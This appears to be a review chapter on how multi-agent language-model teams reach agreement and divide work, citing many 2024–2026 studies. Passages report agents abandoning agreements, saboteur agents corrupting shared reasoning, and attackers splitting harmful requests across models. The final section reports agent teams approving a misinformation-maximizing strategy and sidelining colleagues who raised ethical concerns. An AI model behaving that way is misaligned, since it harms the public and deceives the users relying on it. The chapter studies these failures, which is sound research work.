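De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied an easier case, in which agents see everyone's current choice between two options and have no reason to prefer either. For most models, the chance that an agent picks the first option was close to

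$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right],$$

where $m$ is the share of agents favoring the first option minus the share favoring the second, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the model follows the majority. With a 60:40 split, $m$ is 0.2, and an agent joins the majority with probability 69% if $\beta = 2$ and 83% if $\beta = 4$. A group of $N$ agents agrees quickly only if $\beta$ is above roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models $\beta$ also falls as groups grow, so there is a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group tested. The failures of small models are therefore a poor guide to what stronger ones can do, at least when every agent can see the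 whole group.

Strong models still had trouble when agreement required them to combine facts. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) gave each agent one private fact about a staffing problem. A run succeeded if the group's median answer was within one worker of the correct one for every role and the members' answers were within one worker of each other. Groups of four that shared explanations succeeded in at least 39 of 40 runs with five of the six models, and in 21 of 40 with Claude Haiku 5.5. When groups shared only numbers, the six models together succeeded in 8 of 240 runs.

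In a harder version for six agents, two facts described the same contract in different units, and another cancelled a contract. With explanations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in 40 of 40 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 38, and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 5. Across all six models, the median was accurate in 30% of these runs but the agents disagreed. Gao requested low reasoning effort and never asked the agents to agree, so the low scores don't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol could do the task.

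Gao also removed members partway through some runs, which resembles a crash fault. When the departing member had shared explanations, groups succeeded in 41 of 48 runs if it left silently and 32 of 48 if the system announced its departure, compared with 43 of 48 when nobody left. Gao ran each combination of model, problem and condition only once.

### Answers that change after agreement

In the classical task, a decision is final, but language-model agents that keep talking can change their decisions. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13. After reading one another's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13. The correct answer is 13, so a system that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong one. Weak models change their answers most often. After an exchange with the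 stronger DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1-8B changed its answer on 70 of 90 competition mathematics problems, and its accuracy rose from 3% to 54%. DeepSeek-R1 changed 10 of its 90 answers.

Discussion can also spread mistakes. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) had three copies of a small model debate a question and compared them with three copies that reconsidered it separately for the same number of rounds. Debate was at most about one percentage point more accurate than a simple vote among independent agents, and it raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with separate reconsideration. Agreement among three agents after a debate is therefore little more evidence than one agent's answer.

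The test protocol affects how often agents switch answers. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B switched to the majority's answer on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89% when it could not.

Agents may also agree in words and then act differently. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash divide a shared supply of resources. If their purchases exceeded the supply, both got nothing. Agents abandoned an agreement in 17.1% of 2,880 rounds, and in 41.7% of the rounds that exceeded the supply. Some forgot a split they had proposed themselves. For one pair of models, revealing each agent's goals to the other lowered the rate of abandoned agreements only from 14.8% to 13.8%. A language model classified the abandoned agreements and matched human annotators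 only moderately well, and some of the breaches may have been deliberate attempts to earn more.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Agents can all judge a scientific claim "supported" for reasons that contradict one another. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that distinguishes such cases from agreement on both verdict and reasoning. Each round ends with a signed record of the verdict and the shared reasoning, a signed record of the verdict alone, or an abort.

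The protocol decides whether reasons match by converting each text into a list of numbers and measuring the angle between lists. It accepted texts within 0.65 radians of a central one. But a tenth of the honest texts were more than 0.99 radians from the center, while typical attacks, which kept the right verdict but corrupted the reasoning, were between 0.58 and 0.85. Discarding outliers would therefore remove honest agents along with attackers, or before them. Anand and Pappas's saboteurs were easier to filter out because they chose extreme numbers. When Xu and colleagues required a stricter output format, the spread of honest texts fell about twentyfold, and the attacks stood out.

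### Whether the protocol belongs in the prompt or in code

A designer can describe a protocol in the prompt for the model to carry out, or have ordinary code run the protocol and call the model only for content. Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, using three *AgentsNet* tasks with 16 agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave the agents different amounts of a standard algorithm and measured error as the average of $\ln(1+k^2)$, where $k$ is the number of violations in the final answer.

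| What the agents received | Coloring | Matching | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 1.99 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| Helper steps described in words | 0.55 | 0.78 | 2.21 |
| Helper steps in pseudocode | 0.34 | 0.80 | 3.03 |
| Outline of the main procedure | 1.05 | 1.85 | 2.34 |
| The full algorithm in pseudocode | 0.76 | 2.61 | 3.48 |
| No model, algorithm run as code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents did worse on matching and vertex cover with the full algorithm in the prompt than with no guidance. The same algorithm run as code made no errors. A newer model might follow the pseudocode better, but small error rates would still add up. If 16 agents each carried out ten steps, with 99.9% reliability per step, and any mistake spoiled the result, about one run in seven would fail.

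In harder versions, such as coloring with only three colors, some of the Gemini groups did better than one of the coded algorithms. That algorithm was an exhaustive search, and it was stopped early because it needed more rounds than the agents had.

Code can also run the protocol while models supply the answers. In Ruan and colleagues' system, a coordinator accepts an answer only after enough agents have supported it for several consecutive rounds. The system cut the average delay by a factor of 1.2 to 20 compared with other multi-agent systems, and its accuracy was within 2.5% of theirs. The researchers prove that later answers are never worse than earlier ones, but they assume that an agent shown several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their own data contradict this assumption, since DeepSeek-R1 solved 70% of the competition problems and Llama solved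 only 54% after seeing DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They also prove that the protocol finishes, but only in its basic form. If the designer requires a stable majority, agents that keep changing their answers can delay the decision indefinitely.

A fallback in code can prevent endless delay when agents fail to agree. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) studied agents that had to settle, without talking, which of them would take a contested goal. Five of seven models agreed in the first round in more than 90% of conflicts. Random draws settled the conflicts that remained unresolved, which made up 16.3% of the total for the weakest model, a Llama.

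Most of the failures in these experiments involve jobs that code does reliably, such as counting votes, breaking ties, removing extreme values and holding an agent to a promised quantity. Code cannot judge whether two explanations mean the same thing, and it executes a bad rule as reliably as a good one. Xu and colleagues found a bad tie-break rule in their own published protocol, which took four lines to fix. When honest agents had voted 5 to 3 for one verdict, two saboteurs could make it 5 to 5, and the rule then certified the honest minority's answer.

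Language models can also help write the protocol. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) uses coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, to search for new consensus protocols and measures how fast each one runs. Engineers can test such a protocol or prove it correct before deploying it, and no model has to reinterpret it every round.

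## Dividing one job among language-model agents

Ordinary code could have done the whole job in most of the agreement games. Nobody has such code for writing a compiler or proving a new theorem, so a fleet of agents working on a job like that needs something to divide it among them. This global-to-local compiler is often another language model, the orchestrator, which can leave out part of the goal without reporting an error.

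### How a fleet receives its goal

A user usually types a single request. An orchestrator breaks it into subtasks and sends each one, in writing, to a sub-agent that sees little else. Anthropic described such a system, its Claude Research tool, in June 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's advice to give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of its task. Early versions of the tool had created 50 sub-agents for simple questions.

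A fleet can also work without an orchestrator. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Each agent ran in an endless loop with standing instructions to break the problem into small pieces, track progress and choose what to do next. To claim a task, an agent put a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second one choose again. Agents also left notes on progress and failed attempts, because each new session started with no memory. The agents thus coordinated by stigmergy, as in the TERMES project, but through shared files instead of blocks.

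The tests served as the goal, and Carlini warns that unless the tests are nearly perfect, the agents will solve the wrong problem. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel failed, the bug involved the files given to the new compiler, so agents with different sets of files could work on different bugs.

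After two weeks and just under $20,000, the compiler could build Linux for three types of processor. It still used GCC to compile the code for one step in starting up x86 machines, because its own output was too large.

Anthropic's *long running Claude* recommends autonomous teams for well-scoped work with clear success criteria. But the company suggests that a single agent may be better for a cosmology program in which a small error affects every later calculation, according to dig.watch's *Anthropic outlines AI agent workflows for scientific computing*.

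### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest publicly described run. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI assigned this and the other open Millennium Prize problems to agents running an unreleased model. The agents worked in groups and could message only members of their group.

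Human staff coordinated the groups, asking some to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from every group for new prompts. About 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents proved that the flow can break down. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

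The agents sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) while working on this problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars". Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so unless many messages went to several agents at once, at least nine in ten pairs never communicated directly. OpenAI does not explain how the agents within a group divided the work or chose whom to contact.

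Anthropic's search of DNA databases, announced the same month, gave the agents more control over the division of work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agents received one brief, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and did each task, and a second reviewed the work. Agents could also open new tasks as they went. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 agent sessions, and produced 19 reports for people to review.

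Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' guidance as "only high-level direction". The discovery began on a tangent, when an agent reading raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern. A fixed list of subtasks might not have led the agent to look there.

Both jobs were searches, where thousands of failed attempts do little harm if one succeeds and someone can recognize it. In most engineering work, however, the parts depend on one another.

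### How much faster a team can be

Amdahl's law, from the 1960s, gives the speedup when $s$ workers share a fixed job and a fraction $p$ of it can run in parallel:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose a job consists of 20 functions that take a minute each, and ten of them form a chain in which each needs the one before. One agent takes 20 minutes. If five agents finish the chain before splitting up the rest, they take $10 + 10/5 = 12$ minutes, a speedup of $20/12$, or about 1.67.

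The law assumes that only one agent works during the serial part. If four agents write the independent functions while the fifth works through the chain, the team finishes in 10 minutes and the speedup is 2.

| Functions in the chain | $p$ | Amdahl's law, 5 agents | Best schedule, 5 agents | Limit for any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 3.57 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 |
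| 16 | 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

By Amdahl's law, 10,000 agents can finish a job a thousand times faster than one agent only if less than 0.1% of the work is serial. The law does not cover the benefit of trying more ideas, which is a large part of what using many agents adds to a search.

### Assigned work and self-chosen work

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams on jobs with these three degrees of dependence. One to five agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, wrote 20 functions for a mathematics library, a data analysis or a graphics program. Each function had its own file, description and tests. The researchers ran every condition five times.

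In one experiment, an ordinary program assigned the functions in advance and gave each chain to a single agent. In the other, the agents chose their own work from a shared list.

| Median result | Assigned | Self-chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

Jobs that were more parallel gained more from extra agents, as the law predicts. But the typical team that chose its own work had a speedup of 0.88, which means it took longer than one agent would have. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote files their teammates had written, and started on functions that depended on others not yet written. In one run, three agents claimed the first function at once, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to round to three.

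Agents that chose their own work also sent more messages, especially in larger teams, and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. For 13 consecutive rounds, one agent announced that it was blocked. Assigning the work did not eliminate idle talk, though. In one run with Gemini, 45% of replies achieved nothing, and some only encouraged the teammate that still had work to do.

Letting agents choose their own tasks helped when one agent was slow, because faster agents could take over unfinished tasks. With fixed assignments, everyone had to wait for the slow agent. The median extra wait in assigned teams was 3.91 seconds when half the functions formed a chain and 1.73 seconds when nearly all were independent.

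On the most serial jobs, assigned teams used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent but finished only 1.13 times as fast.

The comparison probably understates the disadvantage of letting agents choose their own work. Runs timed out only when agents chose, and the researchers repeated those runs, which took 91 retries. On the other hand, the program that assigned the work knew every dependency. An orchestrator dividing a real job has to work out the dependencies first, and the researchers did not test how well a language model does that.

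### When a team succeeds more often than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured success instead of speed. It compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same total budget of reasoning steps. The table gives average success for two kinds of team on five of the benchmarks.

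| Type of task | One agent | Orchestrator with workers | Equals that debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Over all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis divides naturally, because one agent can study company filings while another reads the news. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft the wall. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. Their messages used up the budget they needed for thinking.

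Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but this threshold is a rough guide at best. Debating teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. On a sixth benchmark, of command-line tasks, an orchestrator lowered success from 34.4% to 27.8%, even though 34.4% is below the threshold. The researchers' formula explains less than 40% of the variation in performance, although it picks the best of the five arrangements in 87% of the cases set aside for testing.

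They also report that errors grow 17.2-fold among agents that work separately and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause in the transcripts, not the increase in failed tasks. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent.

Because the budget was fixed, the study shows what happens when a team divides the same amount of effort. Large teams usually use far more effort than one agent would. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, while total use kept rising as the team grew. A team of eight may not build the best application, since token use doesn't measure quality.

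### Bad specification and bad coordination

When a fleet fails, its designer needs to know whether to rewrite the instructions or change how the agents work together. Cemri and colleagues classified such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), using 1,642 annotated transcripts from seven frameworks, according to *ToMAS* (2026). *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gives this breakdown of their results:

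- Specification and system design (about 42%): for example, a role is ambiguous or nobody has defined when to stop.
- Coordination between agents (about 37%): for example, agents make conflicting assumptions or fail to pass on information.
- Checking and stopping (the remaining 21% or so): for example, an agent accepts a wrong result or ends the job too early.

Simple changes to prompts were not enough to fix these failures, which called for changes to the structure of the system.

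The first two categories overlap when an orchestrator writes the subtasks. If a user states a requirement and the orchestrator omits it, the sub-agent receives a bad specification and the system as a whole fails to pass on information. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore allows several labels for one failure. It covers only runs that ended with a wrong result, so it cannot show how often the same behavior occurs in successful runs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which studies agents with private information, relies on other agents to label the transcripts and acknowledges that these labelers may have missed some failures.

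*Global Coherence* (2026) analyzes cases in which every agent is right given what it knows, but the team is still wrong. The gate controllers on the one-lane bridge had the same problem. In the paper's tests, varying how the models reasoned did not remove these failures, but making the system keep track of the missing information did.

### Whether well-behaved agents make a well-behaved fleet

A team of agents can also finish its job in a way that its user or the public would reject. Developers train models individually to refuse harmful work, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) argues that interactions between agents create risks of their own. Attackers have already split harmful requests into innocent-looking pieces for separate models to answer. A team might still be safer than a single model, because its members can check each other.

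Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested teams without an attacker in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the teams 12 jobs in which profit or efficiency conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases brought by US regulators, such as raising a bank's profits. The other two were software jobs: recommending news articles to maximize views when false stories attracted more readers, and deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

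Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents served the business goal better than single agents but behaved less ethically. On a seven-point scale based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude, the teams' consulting proposals scored 2.92 points lower. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals received a perfect score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical.

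The transcripts suggest two causes. First, agents with narrow subtasks, such as financial projections, ignored ethical limits that weren't in their instructions. Second, agents that noticed a problem often failed to stop it. Some consultants raised concerns by email, and their colleagues dropped them from later emails. In one news run, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation, and a colleague approved it despite having written a more balanced method.

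These causes support different versions of the argument. An agent that calculates projections for a harmful plan may be behaving well given what it was told. But the agent that approved the misinformation strategy had the information it needed, so it was at fault, even if it would have behaved better alone.

An orchestrator can copy some limits, such as a ban on deceiving customers, into every subtask. Limits on a total are harder to assign. If five agents each choose ten articles, and the user will accept at most two false articles among the 50, giving each agent a limit of two could let ten through. The orchestrator has to divide the allowance among the agents or check the combined list.

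The evidence that teams behave worse is mixed. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the email format. The tasks also deliberately set profit against ethics, so the results do not show how often teams misbehave in ordinary work.

A better model narrowed the ethics gap between single agents and teams in some jobs. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task, single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21, which left the gap at 0.142. Testing only single agents would have shown the improvement in the news task but not the remaining gap.
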